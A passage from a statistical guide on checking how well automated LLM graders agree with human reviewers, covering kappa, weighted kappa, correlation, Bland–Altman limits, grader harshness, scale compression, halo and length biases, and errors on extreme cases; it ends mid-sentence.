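Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the grader. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 97% has a kappa of 0.94 when half the cases are positive, but only 0.60 when 2.5% are. Kappas from samples with different mixes are therefore not comparable, and a kappa from a sample enriched with rare cases does not measure agreement on live traffic. This is also a reason to doubt the common practice of calling any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

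Kappa also does not distinguish misses from false alarms. It would be 0.39 whether all 30 disagreements in the first batch were false alarms, in which case the grader would find every severe conversation, or all 30 were misses, in which case it would find only 10 of 40. The analyst should always publish the four counts used to calculate kappa, along with sensitivity and specificity.

### Weighted kappa for scores on a scale

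Ordinary kappa treats a 7 scored as 6 as no better than a 7 scored as 1. Quadratically weighted kappa, the usual measure in essay scoring, gives larger errors more weight:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between paired scores) / (average squared gap if the scores were paired at random)

A three-point error counts as much as nine one-point errors. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses a formula that shows what else affects the result:

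weighted kappa ≈ *r* × 2*s*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *d*²)

Here *r* is the correlation, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and *d* is the difference between their averages. The fraction is 1 if the averages and spreads match, and smaller otherwise. Suppose a grader's correlation with the reviewers is 0.80 and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 2. If the grader scores two points too low on average, weighted kappa falls to 0.53. If its average is right but its scores have half the reviewers' spread, weighted kappa is 0.64. Weighted kappa alone does not show whether the average or the spread is wrong.

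Casabianca and colleagues point out that weighted kappa is highest when the grader's scores have the same average and spread as the reviewers' scores, even though a narrower spread would give a better PRMSE.

Weighted kappa is also insensitive to a few serious errors. If a grader were wrong by four points on 10 of 1,000 applications, and the scores had a standard deviation of 2, those errors would lower weighted kappa by only about 0.02. This insensitivity could be acceptable if the scores are averaged, but not if they are used to filter applications.

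Weighted kappa, like ordinary kappa, can be very low despite close agreement when nearly every case gets the same score. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tested a system for extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for the form of the summaries, although 78.6% of the paired ratings were identical and none differed by more than a point. Weighted kappa was 0.85 on counts that varied more widely. A sample with almost no variation in quality can't be used to test whether a grader can tell good work from bad.

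Weighted kappa also depends on the scale and the rounding. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, gives an example in which two raters score three pieces of work 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, for a weighted kappa of 0.50. Changing the score they agree on from 3 to 4 raises kappa to just over 0.78, though their disagreements are unchanged.

They also trained graders on essays from a public competition and combined the two human scores in different ways. For one essay question, weighted kappa was 0.675 with the average of the two scores and 0.702 with their sum, while unweighted kappa fell from 0.515 to 0.324. Doubling every score does not change weighted kappa, so the gain probably came from not rounding the average to a whole number.

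### Correlation, intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

Pearson correlation, the usual kind, has this formula:

*r* = covariance of the two sets of scores / (*s*₁ × *s*₂)

The covariance is positive when above-average scores from one side tend to go with above-average scores from the other. Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to ranks, so it measures only whether the two sides put cases in the same order. If reviewers give four applications 3, 5, 7 and 9 and the grader gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.89. Yet the foundation would turn away the application that reviewers scored 7, because the grader gave it a 3. Neither measure detects a grader that scores every case too low by the same amount.

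Correlation also depends on how varied the cases are. Suppose a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.70 with the reviewers' scores. On a set of applications where the grader's scores have half the usual spread, the correlation would fall to about 0.44, even if the grader predicted the reviewers' scores with errors of the same size. For the same reason, the correlation rose when Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, although the grader was no better.

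The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between raters + remaining variance)

This version measures absolute agreement. The consistency version leaves out the variance between raters, so it ignores constant differences between them. If the true variance between cases is 4 and the grader always scores exactly two points below the reviewers, the consistency version is 1 but the absolute version is 0.67. The report has to specify which version it uses, because a grader with a consistency ICC of 0.9 could still have a large offset. Both versions rise when the cases are more varied. If nobody recorded which reviewer scored which case, a one-way version can still estimate how reliable the human scores are, and Uto uses it for that.

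Krippendorff's alpha suits runs in which different reviewers score different cases:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha allows for any number of raters and for missing scores, and the analyst can choose a measure of disagreement that suits labels, ranks or numbers. Like kappa, it is sensitive to rare labels, and both are 0.38 for the first batch of conversations. Alpha treats every rater alike, so adding a poor grader to five good reviewers may lower it only slightly. The analyst should calculate it for the reviewers alone and then again with the grader included.

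A high alpha between repeated runs of one grader shows only that the grader is consistent. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for consistency, yet both strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

### The Bland–Altman plot

None of these statistics gives the size of a typical error in points. A Bland–Altman plot, named after the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, does. Each case is a dot. Its horizontal position is the average of the grader's score and the human score, and its vertical position is the grader's score minus the human one. The analyst draws a line at the mean difference and two more at the limits of agreement:

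limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

About 95% of the differences should lie between these limits if they follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution.

If a later version of the foundation's grader scores applications an average of 0.4 points below the mean of two reviewers' scores, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% limits of agreement are −0.4 ± 2.35, or about −2.8 and 2.0. An application that the reviewers scored 9 could therefore get a 6.2 from the grader and be turned away, while one they scored 5 could get a 7 and go to the panel.

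Whether that is too much depends partly on how much human reviewers differ. If each reviewer's random errors have a variance of 1, as in the earlier example, a third reviewer's differences from the average of the other two would also have a standard deviation of about 1.2, giving limits of about ±2.4. So this grader's scores are about as scattered as another reviewer's would be, and the grader differs from such a reviewer in its 0.4-point offset.

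The limits are estimates, each with a margin of error of about 0.3 points for 200 applications. They can also mislead if the grader is accurate in the middle of the scale and poor at the ends, because one pair of limits then describes neither part. The dots may reveal this pattern, but checking it properly requires separate results for each score band. The foundation has to use its threshold to decide how large a difference is acceptable, because the plot does not show this.

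### The 2012 cut-offs for essay scoring

Many evaluations still use pass marks that Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed in 2012:

- The weighted kappa, or correlation, between grader and human scores is at least 0.70.
- It is less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation of the human scores, is less than 0.15.

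Casabianca and colleagues explain that a grader that reaches 0.70 accounts for roughly half the variance in human scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. The limit of 0.10 is meant to catch a grader that reaches 0.70 on work where people agree much more closely. The limit of 0.15 catches a shift in the average. With a standard deviation of 2, the foundation's offset of 0.4 points is a standardised difference of 0.20, so its grader would fail.

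These checks are sensible for their original purpose, automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests. Williamson and colleagues did not design the guidelines for a grader that works alone or searches for rare harms.

The meaning of the 0.70 figure also depends on the reviewers, because weighted kappa, unlike PRMSE, does not correct for noise in their scores. Uto calculates two ceilings on a grader's agreement with the average of two reviewers' scores. If ρ₁ is the reliability of one reviewer's scores and ρ₂ is that of the average, a perfect grader can reach about √ρ₂, and a grader with the same random error as one reviewer can reach about √(ρ₁ρ₂).

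| Correlation between two reviewers | Perfect grader | Grader as accurate as one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

*Highest weighted kappa to expect against the average of two reviewers, calculated with Uto's formulas.*

Whether 0.70 is a reasonable passing score for a grader depends on how well the human reviewers agree with each other. If reviewers' scores correlate at 0.75, a grader that scores 0.70 is worse than a single reviewer. If they correlate at 0.45, a grader as good as a reviewer would fall short of 0.70. If they correlate at 0.17, roughly the level of agreement in peer review, even a perfect grader would fall short.

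The limit of 0.10 is too lenient when reviewers agree poorly, as the earlier example of a grader at 0.35 showed. A team should calculate the highest agreement a grader could reach with the team's reviewers, and set the pass mark between a useful minimum and that maximum.

### Reporting the result with its uncertainty

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of reporting. Its benchmark asks language models to find formulas that explain scientific data. Automated graders judge whether a model has reproduced a published formula from memory, whether a formula is scientifically valid, and how much of a hidden formula's structure it recovers. Five experts independently labelled 135 items for each judgement, without seeing the grader's labels or the names of the models.

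| Judgement | Exact agreement | Grader–human kappa, with 95% margin | Average human–human kappa, with range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 89% | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.88) |
| Validity | 92% | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) |
| Structure | 66.7% | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) |

*Results of Huang, Liu and colleagues. The kappas for structure are weighted, and the ranges cover the ten possible pairs of experts.*

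Readers can use the table to check the claim that the graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Exact agreement on structure was poor, but the table also shows that the grader was within one level of the experts, on a five-level scale, for 98.5% of items. The margins come from a bootstrap, which redraws the sample at random many times and recalculates kappa each time. The 892 validity checks covered only 135 formulas, so the researchers redrew whole formulas instead of treating each check as independent.

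The results are somewhat less reassuring than "within the human range" suggests. For validity, the grader's agreement is only as high as that of the two experts who agreed least. The comparison also favoured the grader, because the researchers compared it with the majority of five experts but compared each expert with one other. They do report the grader's kappas with individual experts, which ran from 0.66 to 0.88. They also balanced the sample across models and score levels, so, as they acknowledge, it does not show average agreement on the benchmark's ordinary output.

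*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of chatbot behaviour that encourages unhealthy attachment, reports a pooled kappa of 0.71 between the grader and human annotators and 0.76 between the annotators themselves, without confidence intervals. The grader's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86, but each annotator labelled only 30 responses. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.43 runs from about 0.06 to 0.80, so chance could explain much of that range. A second study of 180 responses found a kappa of 0.65 between the grader and annotators and 0.73 between annotators.

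A pooled kappa can hide poor agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested graders on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

Intervals would also show that 200 applications are probably too few to enforce the foundation's margin, which allows the grader's agreement to fall at most 0.05 below the reviewers'. With that sample, a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90% give a kappa of about 0.62 for the pass-or-fail decision, with an interval from roughly 0.48 to 0.75. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 applications. Comparing the grader and the reviewers on the same applications reduces the uncertainty in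 the difference somewhat, but probably not enough. The foundation needs either a larger sample or a wider margin.

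## Finding systematic bias in the grader

A grader's disagreements with the reviewers may be random, or they may lean consistently in one direction, which is bias. Scoring more cases does not remove bias, but a team that can describe it can often correct it.

The later version of the foundation's grader scored applications 0.4 points below the reviewers on average, and the gaps had a standard deviation of 1.2. Over 200 applications, the standard error of that average is 1.2 / √200, or about 0.085, so chance alone would rarely push the average beyond ±0.17. The grader is therefore harsh, meaning it tends to score lower than the reviewers overall. The standard deviation of 1.2 is harder to interpret, because it combines random errors by the grader and the reviewers with any bias that depends on the application.

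Agreement statistics do not separate systematic bias from other disagreement. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, using simulated scores from people and automated graders. Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which means less agreement than expected by chance. They then fitted a regression that included each grader's harshness, removed the harshness from the predicted scores and recalculated alpha, which rose substantially. Most of the disagreement had come from people consistently giving higher scores than the automated graders. Because the data were simulated, the example shows that the method works but not how harsh real graders are.

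### Harshness in twelve graders

In practice, graders can differ greatly in harshness and still have almost the same correlation with human scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 2,377 public essays three times each, after fixing the hypotheses and decision rules. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were English essays from four sets in ASAP, a public 2012 scoring competition. One model became unavailable partway through, so only eleven scored the English essays.

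On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Yet their correlations with the human scores were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all twelve correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation alone would not have revealed the difference in harshness. Weighted kappa, which is sensitive to harshness among other things, ranged from 0.18 to 0.38.

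The human ENEM scores came from essay-correction websites that did not record who marked each essay, so it is uncertain how harsh each model was compared with a properly trained examiner. This uncertainty does not affect the span, which compares the models with each other on the same essays.

Two trained people had scored each English essay, which gives a better yardstick.

| English essay set | Gap between the two trained raters' averages | Span from most lenient to harshest grader | Graders' spread as a multiple of the raters' |
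|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 33% | 14.6 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 22% | 11.0 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 15% | 7.6 |
| 8 | 1.0% | 23% | 8.7 |

*Differences in harshness found by Sunkavalli. The first two columns of figures are shares of each set's score range, and the last compares standard deviations.*

The last column gives the fairest comparison, since a group of eleven will usually contain more extreme members than a pair. Even so, one pair of raters per set is little evidence of how much trained people vary. All eleven models were harsher than the trained raters on all four sets.

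A model's harshness on one task does not reliably predict its harshness on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest model on the ENEM essays but ranked near the middle on the English ones, where Claude Haiku 4.5 was harshest. Rewording the rubric barely changed the order of the models in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed it substantially in English (0.56). Asking for a single overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some models' harshness by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. The foundation would therefore have to measure harshness on its own applications with its own rubric.

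Averaging several runs of a harsh grader helps little, because it reduces only the variation between runs of the same model on the same essay. In the ENEM data, that variation made up 7.8% of the variance in scores. Differences in harshness between models made up 16.7%, and differences between models that varied by essay made up another 14.3%.

### Correcting harshness with a calibration set

The simplest correction uses a calibration set of cases that both people and the grader have scored. The team calculates the average gap between the human and grader scores, then adds it to every later grader score. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 essays and a pass mark of 600. The grader, Amazon's Nova Lite, scored 148 points too low on average.

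| | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| After correction | 10% | 16% | 26% |

*Nova Lite's errors at the pass mark, as shares of all essays, taking the human scores as correct.*

The correction passed most of the essays that had wrongly failed, but it also passed more weak ones. A quarter of the results were still wrong, because adding a constant doesn't fix disagreements over particular essays. Some of the remaining errors may be in the human scores.

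Most of the gain came from small calibration sets. Averaged over the twelve models, the typical error on new essays fell from 191 points to 167 with ten calibration essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Stretching the scores as well as shifting them reduced the error to 154, though the difference from shifting alone was within the margin of error.

### When the model changes

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer models from the same company. All five changes shifted the average score by more than chance could explain.

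| Change of model | Shift in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

*Version shifts measured by Sunkavalli, in points out of 1,000.*

If a school had switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' scores would have dropped by about three-quarters of a standard deviation with no change in their writing. The direction of the change is not predictable either, as the Sonnet models became more lenient and then much harsher.

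A small monitoring set is enough to catch most such changes. The team scores the same 20 essays with both versions and runs a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change is larger than chance would produce. In Sunkavalli's simulations, the test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time each, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The 19-point Opus shift needed about 100 essays. If the change on individual essays has a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error is 11 points with 20 essays and 5 with 100, so a 19-point shift stands out clearly only with the larger set.

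The monitor requires no new human scores, but the team has to run the old version on the monitoring set while that version is still available. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable during Sunkavalli's study when the provider restricted access to it. The monitor also can't show whether the new version is closer to people than the old one, so the team has to recalibrate against human scores to find out. In the simulations, recalibrating on 100 essays removed the 133-point drop on average and left an error of no more than 13 points in 95% of cases.

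Two of Sunkavalli's advance predictions failed. Sunkavalli predicted that a new version would change a model's harshness but not its agreement with people. Weighted kappa clearly moved in four of the five comparisons, so a team that tracks only agreement would often notice a change. Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting for harshness would change which models ranked highest on weighted kappa. The largest reversal was 0.029, well short of the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could only have detected large reversals, so smaller ones remain possible. Harshness clearly matters when a score decides whether someone passes, but the study does not show that it matters for choosing between graders.

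The study is a single-author preprint, and nobody else confirmed when its plan was fixed, although Sunkavalli released the scores and code for others to check. Sunkavalli added the calibration and monitoring tests after the original plan. All the models ran on one hosting platform and had to answer in at most 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), which left no room to reason before scoring. A grader that writes out its reasoning first might behave differently.

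### Harshness that comes from the prompt

A single sentence in the instructions can make a grader harsh. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, graded a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had graded every student, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. With a neutral prompt, the models' average errors ranged from 2.85 to 7.49 points.

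The researchers then told the models to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score and to give no partial credit for code that did not run correctly. The average error rose to 8 points or more for 14 of the 17 models, and three gave almost every student zero. One of those three still did so when the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" and kept the other two instructions, so the word "harsh" was not the cause. Commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also became harsher, but none failed this badly.

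On a machine-learning exam with 1,038 students, the same strict prompt made ten models worse but seven better, because most of the models had been giving marks that were too high and the prompt offset some of that error by lowering them. An analyst who looked only at the size of the errors would have concluded that the prompt improved those seven graders, although it had improved none on the other exam.

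The analyst should report the average signed gap between the grader's scores and the human scores alongside the average size of the error, because errors of similar size can run in opposite directions. One small Gemini model had errors of similar size under a strict prompt and a lenient one, but its scores were 5.44 points too low under the strict prompt and 4.01 too high under the lenient one. The analyst should also count how often the grader gives a zero. A grader that takes three points off every student can have the same average gap as one that gives zero to a tenth of them, but only the first is easy to correct.

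### Scale compression and regression to the mean

Scale compression means scoring weak cases too high and strong cases too low, so that scores bunch in the middle. The obvious test, grouping cases by human score and averaging the gap between the grader's score and the human's in each group, shows compression even in a perfect grader.

Suppose one reviewer's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.75. Take the applications that a reviewer scored 9, which is two standard deviations above average. Some of them deserved a 9. Others deserved an 8 and got a generous reading, and these outnumber the ones that deserved a 10 and got a harsh reading, because applications that deserve an 8 are more common. The average true score of the group is:

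5 + 0.75 × (9 − 5) = 8

A perfect grader would give the applications that the reviewer scored 9 an average of 8, so it would appear to be one point too low, which is half a standard deviation. On applications the reviewer scored 1, it would appear to be one point too high. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect grows as reviewers become less reliable. With a correlation of 0.45, the perfect grader would appear 2.2 points too low on the applications scored 9.

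The reverse happens if the analyst groups cases by the grader's score. The grader's random errors then make the human scores look compressed.

Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement can hide systematic bias in a grader. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on a screening test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. People had scored each drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of 597 drawings, slightly more often than the best model trained specifically for the task. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that they had scored 5. All of these count as agreement in the 92% figure.

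Some of that pattern was bound to appear because the researchers grouped drawings by human score, and errors can only be upward on a 0 and downward on a 5. The specially trained model is a useful control because it was compared with the same human scores on the same scale. It erred towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. This difference is good evidence that GPT-5 compresses the scale, but it is much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

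GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4, and to only 22 of those they had scored 5. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to underuse the end of the scale. It could also mean that GPT-5 doesn't distinguish good drawings from excellent ones the way people do, in which case stretching its scores would not help. Showing GPT-5 five example drawings for each score raised its exact agreement with people from 22% to 52% on drawings they had scored 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those they had scored 0. Removing the medical terms from the prompt, in case they had made its scoring cautious, increased its average error.

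Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, found that people used a narrower range of ratings than the grader did. The grader, GPT-5 mini, rated from 1 to 5 how far chatbots' answers differed unfairly by the user's sex, race or religion, and 47 crowdworkers rated the same cases. People's ratings were on average higher than the grader's where the grader's were low, and lower where the grader's were high. The researchers think this is partly because people read short summaries while the grader read the full answers. But they also grouped the cases by the grader's rating, which would make people's ratings look compressed even if they were not. Each study therefore found compression on the side whose ratings it had not used for grouping, as regression to the mean would produce.

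Comparing the overall spread of scores does not avoid the problem, because reviewers' random errors widen the spread of their scores. In the foundation's example, a perfect grader's scores would have a standard deviation of 1.7, and a single reviewer's would have a standard deviation of 2. In *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a grader built on Google's Gemma model gave mostly middling scores for separate qualities of 48 graduate-admission essays, while people used the whole range. This is weak evidence of compression, because the essays were published samples that the publisher probably chose to illustrate every level.

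The remedy is to group cases by one reviewer's score and measure the grader against another's. If reviewer A gave a set of applications 9, reviewer B's independent scores for them will average about 8. A perfect grader's scores will too, leaving no gap between the grader and reviewer B. A grader that really compresses the scale will still score below reviewer B on the strong applications and above reviewer B on the weak ones.

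This check changed Sunkavalli's conclusion. On the ENEM essays, with only one human score each, the models appeared to score the weakest fifth 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. The English essays had two human scores, so Sunkavalli could apply the remedy to them. The results were mixed:

- On set 1 and set 7, all eleven models compressed the scale.
- On set 2, there was no compression.
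- On set 8, which consisted of long narratives, the typical model did the opposite and exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays.

Compression therefore occurs on some tasks, and the ENEM figures are best read as upper limits. A team has to test for it on its own cases, which is another reason to get two independent human scores for some of them. Adding a constant to every score cannot remove compression, and the errors it causes occur in the cases where they often matter most.

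### One impression spreading across criteria

When a grader scores several criteria at once, a strong impression on one can affect the scores on the others. For example, an exciting research idea might raise an application's budget score. This is called a halo effect in the measurement literature. A high correlation between criteria does not prove a halo effect, because good applicants tend to do well on everything.

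Sunkavalli removed the part of each score that the essay's overall quality, the rater's harshness and the criterion's difficulty could explain, then measured how strongly what remained correlated across criteria. In the planned comparison, the average correlation was 0.26 for models scoring ENEM essays and 0.15 for trained people scoring English ones, which made the models look worse. But the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. When they scored the same English essays on the same criteria, the correlation was higher for people than for models.

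| English essay set | Typical model | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

*Leftover correlation between criteria in Sunkavalli's follow-up check. Higher values suggest a stronger halo effect.*

Sunkavalli regards the question as open, partly because the check was added after the first result was known. The measure is also unstable. The same trained raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the models.

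A cheaper test is to compare the grader's scores when it grades all the criteria in one request with its scores when it grades each one separately. Sunkavalli had six models score each criterion in a separate request, so that no score could influence another, and the typical leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The foundation could try this on about 100 applications. If the criteria become much less correlated when scored separately, an overall impression of the application probably influenced the combined scores, and separate requests are the better choice even though they cost more.

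### Length, style, group and author

Other biases depend on some feature of the case, such as its length or who wrote it. The analyst can test for them with a regression on the gap between the grader's score and the human one:

gap = *a* + *b*₁ × length + *b*₂ × group + … + random error

Here *a* is the grader's average gap on a baseline case, and each *b* is the change in the gap that goes with one feature when the others stay the same. Suppose 40 of the foundation's 200 applications came from first-time applicants. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference in average gap between these 40 and the other 160 has a standard error of about 0.21, so the run could miss a bias of 0.3 points against first-time applicants. If it did find a difference, the regression alone could not show whether the grader scored them too low or the reviewers scored them too high.

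Dubois and colleagues model the scores themselves instead of the gaps. Their ordered regression does not assume that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 9 to 10, and it can handle several graders, reviewers and chatbots at once. The analyst adds a term for each question:

| Question | Term to add |
|---|---|
| Is the grader harsher than people? | Whether a person or the grader gave the score |
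| Does it favour answers from its own model? | Each pairing of a grader with a model that wrote answers |
| Do graders disagree more on some items? | Each pairing of a grader with an item |
| Does it favour long answers? | Length, with a separate effect for each grader |

*Some of the tests described by Dubois and colleagues.*

A grader may score its own model's answers higher because they are better, so its preference has to be compared with that of human judges. If a grader built on model A scores A's answers 1.2 points higher than B's, but people score them only 0.5 points higher, the apparent favouritism is 0.7 points. A second grader built on B gives a further check, since it should favour B's answers more than people do if graders favour their own model.

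The Bridge framework of Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, can test dozens of features at once. It assumes that every score reflects an underlying judgement on a continuous scale, and that the two sides' judgements are related like this:

grader's judgement = β × human judgement + γ × features

If γ is zero for a feature, that feature does not pull the grader away from people. Nobody can observe either underlying judgement, so the analyst works backwards from the scores:

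1. Find the probability that the grader gives each possible score to a case, either from the model's own output probabilities or by running it many times.
2. Convert those probabilities into one underlying value per case.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the human scores from these values and the features.
4. Test whether each γ differs from zero, with a correction for running many tests.

Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six graders and two public collections of chatbot answers, starting with 47 features. In both collections, all six graders scored longer answers lower than people did. On Chatbot Arena, they also gave less credit than people did for creative and engaging answers, and more for bold text.

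The result on length is surprising because earlier research often found that graders favour long answers. The two findings are compatible if people favour long answers even more than graders do. But random error in the grader could also produce this result. Suppose long answers tend to be better and the grader is unbiased but noisy. Length then helps to predict the human score even after the regression controls for the grader's score, so the grader appears to undervalue length. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their results are associations and could mislead if the model's assumptions are wrong.

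The simple regression on the gap avoids this weakness but has another. If the grader compresses the scale and long answers tend to be better, it will score long answers too low even if length itself has no effect on its scores. An experiment avoids both problems. The team can take 50 cases, lengthen each answer without adding substance, and have the grader score both versions. Any consistent change in score is then an effect of length. If people also score both versions, the team can see whether padding changes the grader's scores more than the human scores.

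## Disagreements at the extremes: why they matter more and how to study them

A grader with little overall bias can still misgrade the strongest applications or the most dangerous conversations. Evaluators often give such extreme cases extra weight, but they use "extreme" to mean three different things.

### Three kinds of extreme case

| Which cases | Question they answer |
|---|---|
| Cases people scored at the ends of the scale | Does the grader find the best and worst cases? |
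| Cases the grader scored at the ends | Can anyone rely on a very high or very low score from the grader? |
| Cases with the largest gap between the two scores | What goes wrong when the grader and the reviewers disagree badly? |

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6 and looked at the essays that people had scored at the ends of that scale. The typical model gave a matching score to only 3% of the 72 essays that people had scored 5 or 6, and to only 8% of the 79 that people had scored 1. Yet each model was within one point of the human score on 82% to 95% of all the essays, mainly because 85% of the human scores were between 2 and 4, where a near match is easy.

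Grouping cases by human score can mislead for reasons beyond regression to the mean. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the exaggerated forecasts had an average error of 2.51, against 0.64 for the originals. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecasts had the smaller average error (1.16 against 1.35).

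A foundation that compared graders only on applications its reviewers had scored 9 or 10 could likewise choose one that overrates everything. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate if they know they will be judged only on extreme outcomes. Anyone tuning a grader's prompt would have the same incentive.

Grouping cases by the grader's score avoids this problem, because the reviewers' scores will show that the grader overrates the applications it scores highest. But this grouping can't reveal strong applications that the grader scored in the middle, so the team needs both groupings.

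The largest gaps between the reviewers' and the grader's scores can occur away from the ends of either scale. If reviewers score an application 4 and the grader scores it 8, neither score is extreme, but the grader would send the panel an application that the reviewers would reject. Such cases are useful for finding the causes of disagreement but not for estimating how often the grader is wrong, because selecting the largest gaps also selects the reviewers' worst mistakes.

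### Why extreme cases can deserve more weight

Many organisations act only on cases at one end of the scale. The foundation sends its highest-scoring applications to a panel, and a safety team may escalate only the most severe conversations. This is a reason to check cases near the decision threshold, wherever it is. Confusing a 2 with a 3, or a 9 with a 10, changes nothing if both scores fall on the same side of it.

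A stronger argument is that errors at the extremes can do more harm. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 written medical cases, each in 16 versions. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

| Correct level | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35% |
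| See a doctor within weeks | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 48% |

*Results of Ramaswamy and colleagues for cases with a single correct level.*

The chatbot did badly with both the least and the most urgent cases, but its errors on the most urgent were far more harmful. Most of the patients who could have stayed at home would have made an unnecessary appointment, and none would have gone to an emergency department. The emergency patients it misjudged would have waited a day or two for care they needed at once. This is a reason to give extra weight only to the most urgent cases.

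Language models sometimes handle the most serious cases better than milder ones. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time. They generally recognised emergencies well and more often confused routine appointments with home care. A team therefore has to find out where its own grader fails.

Averages can hide failures on rare cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are severe, and people give each of those a 5 on a five-point scale. Grader A scores 50 routine conversations one point too high, while Grader B gives all 50 severe conversations a 2. Both graders get the rest right.

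| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with people | 95% | 95% |
| Average error, in points | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Severe conversations scored 5 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but less dramatic result from putting 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots. The chatbots recommended too little urgency for 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3% of all questions, but for 8%, 16% and 22% of the high-risk ones. High-risk questions made up a third of this test. They would probably be rarer in ordinary use, so the overall rate would reveal even less about them. The remedy is to report severe cases separately, which a team can do without deciding how much more those cases matter.

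Selection creates another problem, because the cases with the highest grader scores tend to be ones the grader has overrated. Suppose the correlation between grader and human scores is 0.7 and the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that both are bell-shaped and a straight line describes how they are related. Then

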